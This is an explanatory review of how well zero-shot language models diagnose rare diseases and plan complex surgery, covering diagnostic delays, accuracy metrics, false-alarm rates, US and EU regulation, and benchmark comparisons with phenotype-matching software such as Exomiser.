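# Why zero-shot language models fall short of clinical requirements in rare disease diagnosis and surgical planning

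## The two clinical tasks and what zero-shot use means

Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are trained on very large amounts of text and produce text in answer to written requests. Researchers have tried them on many kinds of medical work, including two of the hardest, diagnosing rare diseases and planning complex operations. In the simplest kind of test, called zero-shot use, the researcher describes a patient, states the task and takes whatever the model answers. The model gets no worked examples, no training for the task and no way to look anything up. Most published measurements concern models from 2024 and 2025, and on both tasks the answers have mostly fallen short of what a hospital could rely on.

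### Rare diseases and the wait for a diagnosis

In Europe a disease counts as rare if it affects fewer than 1 person in 2,000. Lucano (2026), in *The Orphanet Nomenclature and Classification of Rare Diseases for Improved Patient Recognition*, gives thresholds of 200,000 patients nationwide for the United States and 1 person in 2,500 for Japan.

Nobody has an exact count of these diseases. Orphanet, a reference catalogue, held 6,527 in July 2025, by Lucano's count. The World Health Assembly's resolution *Enfermedades raras* (2025) gives "more than 7,000". In *How many rare diseases are there?*, Haendel, Vasilevsky and colleagues (2020) merged several catalogues and reached 10,393, though they called the analysis preliminary, and 4,023 of those entries appeared in only one source. Much of the gap comes from differences in what counts as one disease. Developmental and epileptic encephalopathy,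 a severe childhood epilepsy, has over 100 subtypes, each tied to its own gene, according to *Mondo* (Vasilevsky, Toro and colleagues, 2025), which describes a project that reconciles 21 disease catalogues. Orphanet lists subtypes separately and leaves them out of its total, while Haendel and colleagues counted the most specific names they could find.

Together these diseases affect between 3.5% and 8% of people, according to *Systematic benchmarking demonstrates large language models have not reached the diagnostic accuracy* (Reese, Chimirri and colleagues, 2026). Most are far rarer than the legal threshold requires. Lucano reports that 85% of them each affect fewer than one person in a million, or fewer than 60 people in a country of 60 million. Most doctors will never meet a patient with a particular disease this rare, and those who do may not recognise it.

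The often-cited five-year wait for a rare disease diagnosis is an average, raised by a minority of long waits. Faye, Crocione and colleagues (2024), in *Time to diagnosis and determinants of diagnostic delays*, surveyed 6,507 people in Europe with a confirmed rare disease, or their close relatives. Half of the patients were diagnosed within nine months of their first symptom, but a quarter waited more than five years, and the mean was 4.7 years. Patients whose symptoms began between the ages of 10 and 19 waited 10.4 years on average. Patients first saw a doctor after about five months on average, and the remaining 4.3 years passed inside the health system. About 22% consulted at least eight professionals, and 73% had at least one misdiagnosis, which in this survey included having symptoms dismissed or attributed to psychological causes. Because the survey left out people who were still searching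 for a diagnosis, the true wait is probably longer.

*Repercussions of Diagnostic Delay in Rare Diseases*, a 2026 review, cites a Spanish study of 324 patients in which the main factor in delayed diagnosis was doctors' lack of knowledge or experience of rare diseases, followed by too few specialist centres and limited access to genetic testing.

### From findings to a confirmed variant

*Multimodal Sequencing and Reanalysis Approaches to End the Diagnostic Odyssey* (Brownstein, Madden and colleagues, 2026) describes a boy whose case shows how the search for a diagnosis goes. At birth he had slightly low muscle tone, his head lagged behind his body, and he had trouble feeding. He took most of his food through a stomach tube until he was two. His face and the muscles nearest his trunk were weak, and he was late to sit and walk. He had no serious breathing problems. Both parents were healthy.

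A clinical geneticist turns a description like this into phenotype terms from a shared vocabulary called the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO). Here they would include hypotonia, feeding difficulties, proximal muscle weakness and motor delay. Absent findings also matter, so the record can state that the boy had no respiratory failure. In the 5,213 published cases that Reese and colleagues assembled, the average patient had 16 terms. Standard terms let a computer compare one patient with thousands of disease descriptions. Exomiser, a widely used program that contains no language model, ranks genetic diseases by making this comparison, with or without DNA data.

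The doctors then make a differential diagnosis, a list of the diseases that could explain the findings, in order of likelihood. For a weak, floppy baby, the list might include spinal muscular atrophy, the congenital muscular dystrophies and the congenital myopathies, a group of inherited muscle diseases. A muscle biopsy at four months pointed to nemaline myopathy, one of the congenital myopathies, named for the thread-like rods seen in the muscle fibres. But variants in more than ten genes can cause it, and the doctors could not tell from the biopsy which gene was responsible.

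Gene sequencing is meant to settle that. An exome test reads the small part of the DNA that codes for proteins, while a genome test reads nearly all the DNA. Either can leave hundreds of candidate variants, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Large Language Models for Rare Diseases*, a 2026 meta-analysis. The laboratory discards variants that are common in the general population, then checks whether the affected gene fits the patient's findings and whether the pattern of inheritance makes sense. The boy's 2021 exome test found nothing to report. A separate panel of muscle-disease genes found a harmful variant in the gene *RYR1*, but only on one copy, and his healthy father carried it too. The panel also found a variant in a second gene, *KLHL40*, that nobody could classify as harmful or harmless.

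Years later, Brownstein's team reanalyzed the old data, added newer tests and discussed the case in weekly meetings. They found two *KLHL40* variants, one on each copy of the gene, and muscle RNA supported the finding. That gave the family a confirmed variant, the end point of the pathway.

Most families do not get that far on the first test. Brownstein and colleagues put the success rate of exome sequencing between 25% and 58%, with genome sequencing solving up to 8% more. The French national programme found a cause in 3,895 of 12,737 patients, or 30.6%, according to *PFMG2025*. *From Single Cells to Diagnosis*, a 2026 review, estimates a lower rate in routine practice than in research, at 20% to 25%. So in ordinary care, sequencing more often leaves two thirds or more of patients undiagnosed, rather than the commonly quoted half. Some of them have a variant that the test cannot detect.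 Others have one in a gene not yet linked to a disease, or one that, like the boy's, the laboratory detects but cannot interpret.

A language model could help at several of these points, for instance by pulling phenotype terms out of clinic notes. In most published tests, the researcher supplies the findings and the model returns a differential diagnosis as a ranked list of diseases.

### The decisions inside a surgical plan

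Planning a complex operation, such as one for a tumour in the head of the pancreas, involves a sequence of decisions that each draw on different evidence.

The first decision is whether to operate. The surgeon needs a CT scan to see whether the cancer has spread and whether it has grown around the large arteries nearby. Blood tests and often a biopsy provide further information. Poor heart or lung function, poor nutrition or the patient's own wishes can each rule out an operation. For cancer, a tumour board of surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and pathologists usually makes this decision. The board may well recommend chemotherapy first and another scan afterwards.

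If the answer is yes, the surgeon chooses an approach, meaning the route to the tumour. In the abdomen this is largely a choice between one long incision and several small ones, with or without a robot. The choice depends on scars from earlier operations, how close the tumour lies to major vessels, and what the surgeon does well. In brain surgery the approach can be the hardest part of the plan, because the surgeon must work out from MRI scans which path spares the areas that control speech and movement.

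The standard operation removes the head of the pancreas, the first part of the small intestine, the gallbladder, part of the bile duct and sometimes a section of a major vein. Removing more tissue lowers the chance of leaving cancer behind but raises the chance of complications. Surgeons use scans and guidelines to plan how much to remove, and during the operation a pathologist can freeze and examine the cut edge within minutes.

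In surgical planning, the order of steps matters as much as the steps themselves. Before cutting through the pancreas, the surgeon checks the liver and the lining of the abdomen for spread and confirms that the tumour can be separated from the vessels behind it. Because the cut is hard to reverse, a plan that lists every correct step but puts the cut first could commit a patient to an operation that cannot cure them. The surgeon relies on anatomy, training and, during keyhole surgery, video from the camera.

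Finally, the team agrees on what to do if something unexpected happens. If the surgeon finds a small deposit in the liver that the scan missed, they usually stop, and perhaps bypass a blocked intestine for comfort. If there is cancer at the cut edge, they may take another slice, and if the vein bleeds heavily, they may call a vascular surgeon.

Scoring a surgical plan is harder than scoring a diagnosis. A laboratory can often confirm a genetic diagnosis, but two good teams may defend different plans for the same patient, so researchers tend to score a model by how often it agrees with surgeons or a tumour board. The type of input also matters, because a text-only model has to work from someone else's written account of a scan, while a vision-language model can also take images or video.

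### How a language model is trained and prompted

Developers begin with a neural network, a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage, pre-training, the network predicts the next word (strictly, the next fragment of a word) throughout an enormous body of text, and developers repeatedly adjust the weights to reduce its errors. A network that has only been pre-trained continues text well but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. After release, its weights normally stay fixed.

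The prompt is the text that a user sends. The model computes which text fragment is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats until the answer is complete. Its answers about nemaline myopathy depend on what its weights retained from the training text, because it has no internal table of diseases. These answers can be fluent but false, and researchers call such plausible errors hallucinations.

*Large language models for disease diagnosis* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a review of several hundred studies, breaks a typical prompt into an instruction, context, the patient's data and a description of the desired output. Reese and colleagues built their prompts automatically from a template that lists the patient's sex, the age when symptoms began, the age at the last examination, the findings present and the findings absent. For the boy with weak muscles, the ways of using a model differ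 as follows.

| Way of using the model | What the model has to work with | Do the weights change? |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | The boy's findings and a request for ten diseases in order of likelihood | No |
| Worked examples (few-shot) | The same, plus a few other patients' findings with their confirmed diagnoses | No |
| Step-by-step prompting | The same as zero-shot, plus an instruction to reason through the findings before answering | No |
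| Fine-tuning | The zero-shot prompt, sent to a model that someone has trained further on, say, thousands of solved cases | Yes, beforehand |
| Retrieval | The findings, plus passages that a search program has fetched, such as catalogue entries on congenital myopathies | No |
| Agent system | The findings, plus tools: the model can search the literature, run Exomiser, read the results and search again | Usually not |

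DeepRare, an agent system for rare diseases, extracts phenotypes, ranks variants, reviews guidelines and analyzes databases in one sequence, according to *AI agents in clinical practice*, a 2026 review.

The same rows apply to surgery. In the zero-shot case, the model would get the pancreas patient's history, the scan report and a request for a plan. With retrieval, it would also get the relevant pages of a treatment guideline.

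Some uses are harder to classify as zero-shot. Step-by-step prompting adds no medical information, so its results still count as zero-shot, although Zhou and colleagues treat it as a separate technique. The difference between step-by-step and plain prompting has also shrunk, because developers now train many models to reason at length without being told to. Using a medical model such as Meditron, which its developers trained further on medical text, counts as fine-tuning even when the user simply asks it a question. A chat assistant that searches the web before it replies is using retrieval, even if the user doesn't realize it.

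Researchers have also mostly tested models zero-shot. Among the 278 studies in Zhou and colleagues' review that relied on prompting, 194 used zero-shot prompts, 37 used step-by-step prompting, and 35 used worked examples. Carbonari, Veltri and Guzzi (2024), in *Decoding Rarity*, found the same pattern in the smaller literature on rare diseases, where the prompt often just told the model to answer as a health professional.

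### Top-k accuracy

When a model returns a ranked list, the usual score is top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the right answer is among the first k suggestions. Some papers call it Recall@k or Hit@k. Suppose a researcher gives a model five solved cases and asks for ten diseases for each. The right disease comes first in cases A and B, third in case C and eighth in case D, and it is missing from the list in case E.

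Top-1 accuracy is then 2 out of 5, or 40%. Top-3 accuracy adds case C, for 60%, and top-10 accuracy adds case D, for 80%. The score never falls as k grows, so a figure reported without its k is hard to interpret.

Reported accuracy also depends on what counts as a correct answer, so two papers can report different accuracies for identical answers. If the confirmed diagnosis is "geleophysic dysplasia 2" and the model answers "geleophysic dysplasia", a strict scorer marks it wrong. Reese and colleagues accept it, since no one could tell the subtypes apart without DNA data. People who score by hand also often disagree. In an earlier study of 80 teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which Reese and colleagues cite, two scorers gave the same mark only 66% of the time.

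A doctor reading the lists would not have the researcher's answer key. In case D, the correct disease is ranked below seven wrong ones, each of which might prompt a test, and the list for case E looks just like the other four.

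## What a tool must show before clinical use

A hospital cannot judge whether a tool is fit for use from a single accuracy figure. Top-k accuracy counts all misses equally, and researchers usually measure it on past cases with known answers. The hospital also needs to know how the tool compares with current practice, how dangerous its errors are, whether its stated confidence matches how often it is right, and whether it gives the same answer when given the same case again. Clinicians must be able to check its advice, and someone must have tested it on new patients.

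### What an accuracy score leaves out

A tool should at least match whatever it would replace. A model that puts the right disease first in 40% of cases would be useful if geneticists managed 30% on the same cases, but pointless if Exomiser managed 60%. The comparison is fair only if both sides start from the same findings, because a summary written after the diagnosis is easier to work from than the original notes a doctor reads. For a complex operation, researchers should compare the tool with a surgeon or a tumour board. If the tool is meant to assist doctors, they should compare doctors who have it with doctors who don't, since people sometimes ignore good advice and follow bad advice.

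Two tools with the same accuracy can also do different amounts of harm. For the floppy baby in the previous section, a model might name the wrong subtype of nemaline myopathy, and a gene panel would probably correct the error. If the baby had spinal muscular atrophy and the model left it off the list, the error could be much worse, because treatments for that disease work best when started early. So a useful evaluation counts dangerous errors separately.

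Calibration is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose a model gives 90% confidence to its first choice for each of 100 patients. It is well calibrated at that level if about 90 of those choices are correct, and overconfident if only 60 are. Doctors would want to know this when deciding whom to test first, and some teams that reanalyze genomes already ask models for confidence scores. But calibration isn't enough, because in a clinic where one patient in 50 has a certain disease, a model that gave every patient a 2% chance of having it would be perfectly calibrated without helping to identify who has it.

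Most chat models choose each fragment of text partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers, as researchers have seen in surgical advice. Suppose two models are each right 70% of the time, but one is always right about the same 70 patients in 100 and always wrong about the other 30, while the other has a 70% chance of being right about each patient. Repeating the question helps only with the second model, where a majority vote over many runs would usually give the right answer. The first model would give the same wrong answers each time, which would make them look reliable.

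A tool must also give clinicians evidence they can check. Zero-shot models readily give reasons for their answers, but they can hallucinate those reasons. A geneticist can check a catalogue entry, a published case or a variant in a database, and a surgeon can check a guideline or a measurement on a scan.

Finally, a tool that scores well on published cases may not do as well on new patients. Some of those cases may have been in the model's training data, a problem called contamination, and published cases are often cleaner and more typical than ordinary ones. A stronger test is a prospective study, in which researchers fix the method before applying it to patients as they arrive.

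### Why most alarms for a rare disease are false

Rarity creates a further problem, even for a good test. Suppose a disease affects 1 person in 10,000, and a test flags 90% of the people who have it (the test's sensitivity) and clears 99% of those who don't (its specificity).

If a health service tests a million people, 100 of them have the disease and the test finds 90. Of the 999,900 who do not have it, the test wrongly flags 1%, or 9,999. That makes 10,089 positive results, of which 90 are right, or 0.9%. The general formula is:

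share of positives that are right = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [(sensitivity × prevalence) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

Prevalence is the share of the tested group that has the disease. A positive result from the same test is far more likely to be correct in a specialist clinic where 1 patient in 50 has the disease than in a group where the disease is much rarer.

| Who takes the test | Share with the disease | Correct alarms per million tested | False alarms per million tested | Positives that are right |
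|---|---|---|---|---|
| General population | 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| People whose doctor has noticed something unusual (illustrative) | 1 in 1,000 | 900 | 9,990 | 8.3% |
| Specialist clinic | 1 in 50 | 18,000 | 9,800 | 64.7% |

If everyone were screened with this test, it would send about 111 healthy people for follow-up for each patient it found. For even half of its alarms to be correct, its specificity would have to reach about 99.991%. Adding a second, independent test of the same quality would raise the share of correct alarms to about 45%. Running the same language model again would not have the same effect, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. For a disease that affects one person in a million, about 1 alarm in 11,000 from a single test would be correct, and most rare diseases are rarer than that.

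Referral is more promising. If a family doctor uses the tool only on puzzling patients, perhaps 1 alarm in 12 is right. That may be enough to justify an appointment with a geneticist, but not a biopsy. In the specialist clinic, nearly 2 alarms in 3 are right, which is a reasonable basis for choosing the next test but not for treatment.

Even the clinic figure may overstate the tool's performance. Patients in a muscle clinic who don't have nemaline myopathy often have a condition that resembles it, so a test that correctly rules out the disease in 99% of healthy people may do so in a much smaller share of these patients. If specificity fell to 90% there, only about 16% of positive results would be correct.

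Most published tests of language models don't measure how often a model would suggest a rare disease to someone with a common complaint. The cases that Reese and colleagues assembled all came with a diagnosis, so a score on them shows only how often a model finds the disease in someone who has one. A model that must always return ten diseases will also return ten for a healthy person.

### Errors in a diagnosis and errors in a plan

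Doctors usually catch a wrong suggestion on a differential diagnosis before it does much harm. They order a gene test or a biopsy, the result does not fit, and they keep looking. The patient has lost time and perhaps had an unnecessary procedure. Leaving out the correct diagnosis is more dangerous, because nothing prompts anyone to look again.

A surgical plan goes through fewer checks than a diagnosis, and they come later. The tumour board can reject the plan, and the surgeon can still stop before cutting through the pancreas, but the cut cannot be undone. A patient who should have had chemotherapy first may face months of recovery from an operation that did not help.

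Planning errors are also harder to recognise afterwards than diagnostic errors. A laboratory test can show that a diagnosis was wrong, but nobody can see how the same patient would have done under a different plan. If a model wrongly advises against operating, the patient may die of the cancer and the record will look like the ordinary course of the disease. A diagnostic tool that ranks the right disease third can still be useful because laboratory tests can check its suggestions. For a planning tool, average agreement with surgeons is of little use unless researchers also examine the worst disagreements, including steps in the wrong order.

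### When a model counts as a medical device

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be one. Congress exempted some software that supports clinical decisions in 2016. The agency explains how it applies the exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance that it issued on 29 January to replace a version from 6 January. The guidance is not binding, but it shows where the agency intends to enforce the law. Software falls outside the device rules if it meets all four of these criteria:

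1. It does not analyze medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing or a DNA sequence.
2. It works with medical information, such as symptoms, single test results, written reports and guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health professional without replacing or directing that person's judgment.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

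Applied to the two tasks, the criteria give roughly these results.

| What the software does | Likely position in the United States |
|---|---|
| Ranks possible diagnoses for a geneticist from written symptoms and laboratory values | Can stay outside the device rules |
| Ranks diagnoses from a file of the patient's DNA variants | Device, because the FDA treats the file as a pattern |
| Ranks diagnoses from a photograph of the patient's face | Device, even if nobody took the photograph for medical reasons |
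| Lists treatment options for a surgeon from the history and a radiologist's written report | Can stay outside the device rules |
| Builds a surgical plan from the CT scan itself | Device |
| Tells the surgeon what to do about sudden bleeding | Device, because the surgeon has no time to review the basis |
| Gives a diagnosis directly to a patient | Device, because the user is not a professional |

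A single written operative plan is harder to classify. The FDA holds that software fails the third criterion when it issues a specific treatment directive, but the agency does not intend to enforce the rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a set of slides from an FDA presentation, applies this policy to a treatment plan for cognitive impairment that a professional revises and finalizes. It also applies the policy to a differential diagnosis, including one that names a single disease when the alternatives are highly improbable. None of the FDA's examples is a written plan for an operation, and the policy does not apply when more than one plan is defensible.

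The fourth criterion may be the hardest for a general language model. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how they developed and validated the software, what data they used, and which information about the patient was missing. In one FDA example, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram was trained on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA still classes it as a device, partly because doctors cannot see enough about the data to judge whether the results apply to their own patients. Developers of a general model may not have this information themselves, since they typically cannot know everything in their training data, as the FDA noted in a 2024 paper for its advisory committee. The law firm McDermott has warned makers of tools built on language models to consider whether doctors can really complete the review.

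The FDA is concerned about automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. A doctor may follow bad advice, or fail to act because no alert appeared. The FDA expects this bias to be worse under time pressure, so it does not accept that a doctor can independently review software meant for urgent decisions.

These requirements depend on what the product is for. The FDA does not currently oversee an ordinary chatbot that a doctor types a case into, MedTech Dive reported in September 2026, but a company that sells the same model as a diagnostic product may be selling a medical device. By then the FDA had authorized more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, but none used generative AI, which includes language models.

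European law also starts from the maker's purpose, but it has no matching list of exemptions. Obelis Group's *AI Medical Devices* (2025) describes medical device software as software meant to fulfil a medical purpose, alone or in combination. A product that ranks diagnoses from typed symptoms could therefore be a device in France but not in the United States. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment decisions generally needs assessment by an independent organisation called a notified body before it goes on sale.

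The EU's AI Act adds a second set of duties. According to GMP Publishing's summary of joint guidance from two EU advisory groups, AI is "high-risk" if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and that device needs a notified body's assessment. A language model sold for diagnosis or surgical planning would normally meet both conditions. Its maker would then have to meet requirements on data governance, transparency, human oversight and monitoring after sale, as listed in NSF's *EU Commission publishes FAQ on interplay between MDR, IVDR and AI Act* (2025).

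Those requirements do not apply yet. The EU amended the act in 2026 and moved the date for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one standard, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing its research service keeps up to date. The industry body MedTech Europe (2026) had wanted a single route through device law and complained that the EU had exempted industrial AI but not medical devices. For now, a maker has to satisfy the device rules and prepare for the act's requirements.

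### How much evidence comes from real patients

Few studies have tested language models in conditions close to clinical use. *Testing and Evaluation of Health Care Applications of Large Language Models* (Bedi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 519 studies published between January 2022 and February 2024. Only 5% used data from real patient care. Such data can come from old records, so the share that followed new patients was probably smaller. Nearly half of the studies tested medical knowledge, for example with licensing exam questions. Accuracy was the main measure in 95% of them, while about 1% looked at calibration or uncertainty. Only one study was in medical genetics. Trials published since the review period may have filled some of these gaps.

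In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) summarises. The agency is considering a two-stage assessment that borrows from the way doctors qualify. A maker would first run the product on standard test sets, then confirm the results in conditions closer to the clinic. The second stage could involve old cases with real patient inputs, actors playing patients, a prospective study, or shadow deployment, in which the software runs on current patients but does not influence their care. The FDA stresses that the paper is not guidance and changes no policy. RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists, reported that the paper drew more than 500 comments.

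The agency also asked whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz doubts that it will, since it has been reluctant to do so before. For rare diseases, monitoring would be slow in any case, because a study of the general population would have to enrol a million people to include 100 patients with the disease in the example above. Researchers can instead recruit people who already have an unexplained illness and count correct diagnoses across many diseases together. That shows whether a tool helps such patients overall, but it leaves very few cases for judging its performance on any one disease.

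## How often unaided models name the right rare disease

Genetics laboratories already use software such as Exomiser to rank possible rare diseases. In the largest published comparison, which tested language models released between 2023 and early 2025, Exomiser ranked the correct disease first in 35.5% of cases, and the best model did so in 23.6%. Other researchers have reported a score as high as 78.9% for a model, and in tests from 2026 one newer model performed roughly as well as the software. Much of this variation comes from differences in the cases and in how the answers were scored.

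### How phenotype-matching programs rank diseases

Programs such as Exomiser compare a patient's phenotype terms with a reference profile of each disease. Curators build each profile from published reports, recording which phenotype terms the patients had. The Human Phenotype Ontology project has profiles for 8,333 rare diseases, according to *Consistent performance of large language models in rare disease diagnosis* (Chimirri, Caufield and colleagues, 2025).

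A match on an unusual finding should count for more than a match on a common one. The standard way to weigh a term is its information content (IC):

IC = −ln(diseases with the term ÷ all diseases)

Suppose the catalogue holds 8,000 diseases. A term shared by 4,000 of them scores −ln(0.5), or 0.69, while a term shared by only 8 scores −ln(0.001), or 6.9, ten times as much. A term that appeared in every profile would score zero, because it would not help distinguish one disease from another.

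The simplest matching program adds up the scores of the terms that the patient and the disease have in common. For the boy with weak muscles from the first section, with invented counts, the sum might look like this:

| Finding | Diseases with the term, out of 8,000 | IC | In the profile of spinal muscular atrophy? | In the profile of nemaline myopathy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low muscle tone | 4,000 | 0.69 | Yes | Yes |
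| Feeding difficulties | 1,000 | 2.08 | Yes | Yes |
| Thread-like rods in the muscle fibres | 8 | 6.91 | No | Yes |
| Total | | | 2.77 | 9.68 |

Without the biopsy, the two diseases would tie. Real programs also use the ontology's hierarchy, in which "absence seizure" is a type of "seizure". A disease whose profile contains the specific term also counts as having the broader one, so a vague record can still match it. Broad terms therefore appear in many profiles and score low.

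Exomiser goes beyond adding up shared terms by also using data from laboratory animals and networks that link related genes (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026, *A specialized reasoning large language model for accelerating rare disease diagnosis*). If it has the patient's DNA data, it filters the variants by how common they are and how harmful they look before it ranks the genes.

LIRICAL, another of these programs, treats each finding as if it were a medical test. For every disease it calculates a likelihood ratio:

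likelihood ratio = share of patients with the disease who have the finding ÷ share of other patients who have it

If 90% of patients with a disease have a finding and 3% of other patients do, the finding has a likelihood ratio of 30, so it multiplies the odds of that disease by 30. If the doctor looked for the finding and it was absent, the ratio is 10% ÷ 97%, or about 0.1, which lowers the odds. A finding that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds.

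LIRICAL multiplies the ratios. If all 8,000 diseases start out equally likely, two findings that each have a ratio of 30 would raise one disease's probability from 1 in 8,000 to about 10%. A third such finding would raise it to 77%, and a fourth to 99%.

The multiplication assumes that findings are independent. In a weak baby they often aren't, because poor feeding and a lagging head can have the same cause, and the final probability can then be far too high. In *One Score, Two Decisions*, Jiang, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran LIRICAL on 939 patients with very rare diseases, and its stated probability was at the top of the scale for 79.8% of them. A doctor could not use that probability to tell safe answers from doubtful ones, although the ranking might still be good.

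Unlike language models, all of these programs can only rank diseases that someone has profiled, and they can only read phenotype terms.

### The benchmark of 5,213 published cases

Reese and colleagues ran the main comparison of language models and Exomiser, published in final form in the *European Journal of Human Genetics* in February 2026. They used 5,213 solved cases from 726 publications, covering 378 genetic diseases. They ran Exomiser on phenotype terms alone, without the patients' DNA variants, so that both approaches had the same kind of evidence.

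None of the three medical models tested did as well as the four general ones: o1-preview, o1-mini and GPT-4o from OpenAI, and Gemini 2.0 Flash from Google.

The models answered with disease names and Exomiser with catalogue codes, so the team needed a way to score both. They did not ask the models for codes, because models often invent them. Software looked up each name in Mondo, the merged disease catalogue from the first section, trying exact names and synonyms first and then the closest match above a set threshold. This matched about 95% of the answers. The rest got no credit, even if a doctor would have recognised them as correct.

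An answer counted as right if its Mondo entry was the confirmed disease, an equivalent entry or a close parent. For a patient with geleophysic dysplasia subtype 2, "geleophysic dysplasia" was enough, but "skeletal disorder" would be too far up the hierarchy to count. With this rule, doctors did not need to judge each answer.

The best model, o1-preview, ranked the right disease first in 23.6% of cases, in its top three in 31.2% and in its top ten in 36.8%. Exomiser's figures were 35.5%, 46.3% and 58.5%. The right disease was missing from o1-preview's top ten for about 3,300 of the 5,213 patients and from Exomiser's for about 2,160, so neither would be safe as the only source of suggestions.

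### What could have tilted the comparison

Reese and colleagues had a stake in the result, because Exomiser comes from the Monarch Initiative, a research consortium to which some of them belong. One of them, Damian Smedley, was also lead author of the 2015 paper that described the program. But they published every case, prompt and answer, so anyone can check the scoring or run another model on the same patients.

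A more serious problem is that Exomiser's reference profiles may come partly from the patients in the test, since curators use case reports to build the profiles and the test cases are also case reports. Jiang and colleagues measured this overlap in a later, larger version of the same collection, with 10,374 cases. Among patients with ultra-rare diseases, which affect fewer than 1 person in 100,000, 60.6% came from a publication that had also contributed to the profile of their disease. Among patients with less rare diseases, the share was 74.5%.

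To see how much this matters, Jiang and colleagues built their own matching program based on information content. For each patient, they deleted from the correct disease's profile any term that came only from that patient's publication. This lowered top-1 accuracy on ultra-rare diseases from 49.4% to 25.6%. Deleting every term the publication mentioned, even those that other publications supported, lowered it to 5.2%.

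The strict version probably removes too much, since a finding typical of a disease remains typical when another report mentions it. On 243 ultra-rare cases that other groups had collected independently, the same program scored 23.0%, close to its score under the milder correction. Nobody has made this correction for Exomiser, so the true size of its lead in the Reese benchmark is uncertain.

The overlap also favoured the language models, which had probably trained on many of the same reports. Nobody has removed those reports from their training data.

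Exomiser normally uses DNA data as well as phenotype terms, and withholding the DNA data lowered its score. Reese and colleagues cite earlier work in which Exomiser, given both, ranked the correct gene first in 82.6% of 4,877 solved cases from a British genome project. A laboratory that already has a patient's exome would therefore get much better results from the program than 35.5% suggests. Reese and colleagues did not test whether a list of variants would also improve a language model's results.

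The benchmark may, however, understate what newer models can do. Its oldest model, Meditron-70B, dates from December 2023, and o1-preview came out in September 2024. The team also did not tune the prompts for o1-preview. The results are therefore better evidence about the models of 2024 than about those of late 2026.

### The same kind of test in ten languages

Many of the same researchers then tested whether the language of the prompt matters. Chimirri and colleagues took 4,917 cases covering 360 diseases from a newer version of the collection and built a zero-shot prompt for each case in English, Chinese, Czech, Dutch, French, German, Italian, Japanese, Spanish and Turkish. The models had to answer in English so that the same software could score every answer.

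GPT-4o ranked the right disease first in 19.9% of cases in English. In the other languages, the rate ranged from 16.9% in Japanese to 20.6% in Dutch. English has far more training text than Czech, with 43% of the pages in a widely used web archive against 1.0%, yet GPT-4o still got about 18% right in Czech. Meditron3-70B, a medical model, was less accurate overall but similarly consistent across languages.

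The Japanese score is slightly inflated because it excludes 247 prompts for which GPT-4o gave no usable diagnosis. Counting them as misses would lower it to 16.1%.

Experts had translated the standard phenotype terms in these prompts, and physicians or medical researchers had written the template that held them. The result therefore shows that GPT-4o can work from a clean list of findings in Czech, which is an easier test than notes a Czech doctor typed between appointments.

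The study also helps explain Exomiser's large lead in top-10 accuracy. Across both models and all ten languages, Chimirri and colleagues collected 98,340 lists containing about 544,000 diseases, an average of between five and six per list. A top-10 score for a model that stops after five or six names is closer to a top-5 score. Reese and colleagues used the same software to write their prompts, so if their models gave similarly short lists, part of the gap in top-10 accuracy comes from Exomiser's longer lists. List length would not affect the gap in top-1 accuracy.

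### Studies in which models scored much higher

The most striking result in favour of the models comes from *Comparative analysis of large language models on rare disease identification* (Ao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which tested four models on 152 Chinese cases covering 66 rare diseases and asked each model for five diagnoses per case. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model from Anthropic, included the right disease in 78.9% of cases, while "human physicians" scored 26.3%.

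To make the test realistic, the team removed genetic results, biopsies and anything else that would give away the answer, and used only records from before the diagnosis. The models received the history, examination and routine laboratory results, which is roughly what a general hospital has at the start.

But the 78.9% includes every case where the right disease appeared anywhere among five guesses. Ao and colleagues also report that Claude 3.5 Sonnet put the right disease first in 64.5% of cases, Gemini Advanced in 51.3%, GPT-4o in 46.1% and Llama 3.1 405B in 36.8%. These scores are still high, and even the lowest is slightly above Exomiser's on the Reese cases.

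The figure for physicians is much less reliable because it comes from one person. The team recruited three senior kidney specialists, but two withdrew because the cases were too hard. The third finished all 152 but could not always name five possible diseases for a case. The cases included phenylketonuria, autoimmune encephalitis and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, which a kidney specialist would rarely diagnose. The study therefore offers little evidence about how the models compare with geneticists, or even with a typical group of hospital doctors.

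An earlier claim that models match specialists comes from *RareBench* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), which assembled 2,185 cases of 421 rare diseases, about half from published collections and half from Peking Union Medical College Hospital. The team tested eleven models, mainly with zero-shot prompts that told the model it was a rare disease specialist, and asked for the ten most likely diseases. They reported that the November 2023 version of GPT-4 performed as well as senior doctors from five specialties. That model is now obsolete, but other teams still use the cases.

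*RareArena* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) is the largest collection, drawn automatically from published case reports. In its screening task, with 49,760 cases, the text stops before any confirmatory test. In its confirmation task, with 22,901 cases, the text includes everything up to the diagnosis. GPT-4o ranked the right disease first in 33.1% of screening cases and in its top five in 56.9%. For confirmation cases, the figures were 64.2% and 85.9%.

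A confirmation case may include a genetic test result, so naming the disease can sometimes require only reading the report correctly. The screening task is closer to the point when a doctor needs help, and its top-1 score is near those in the Reese benchmark.

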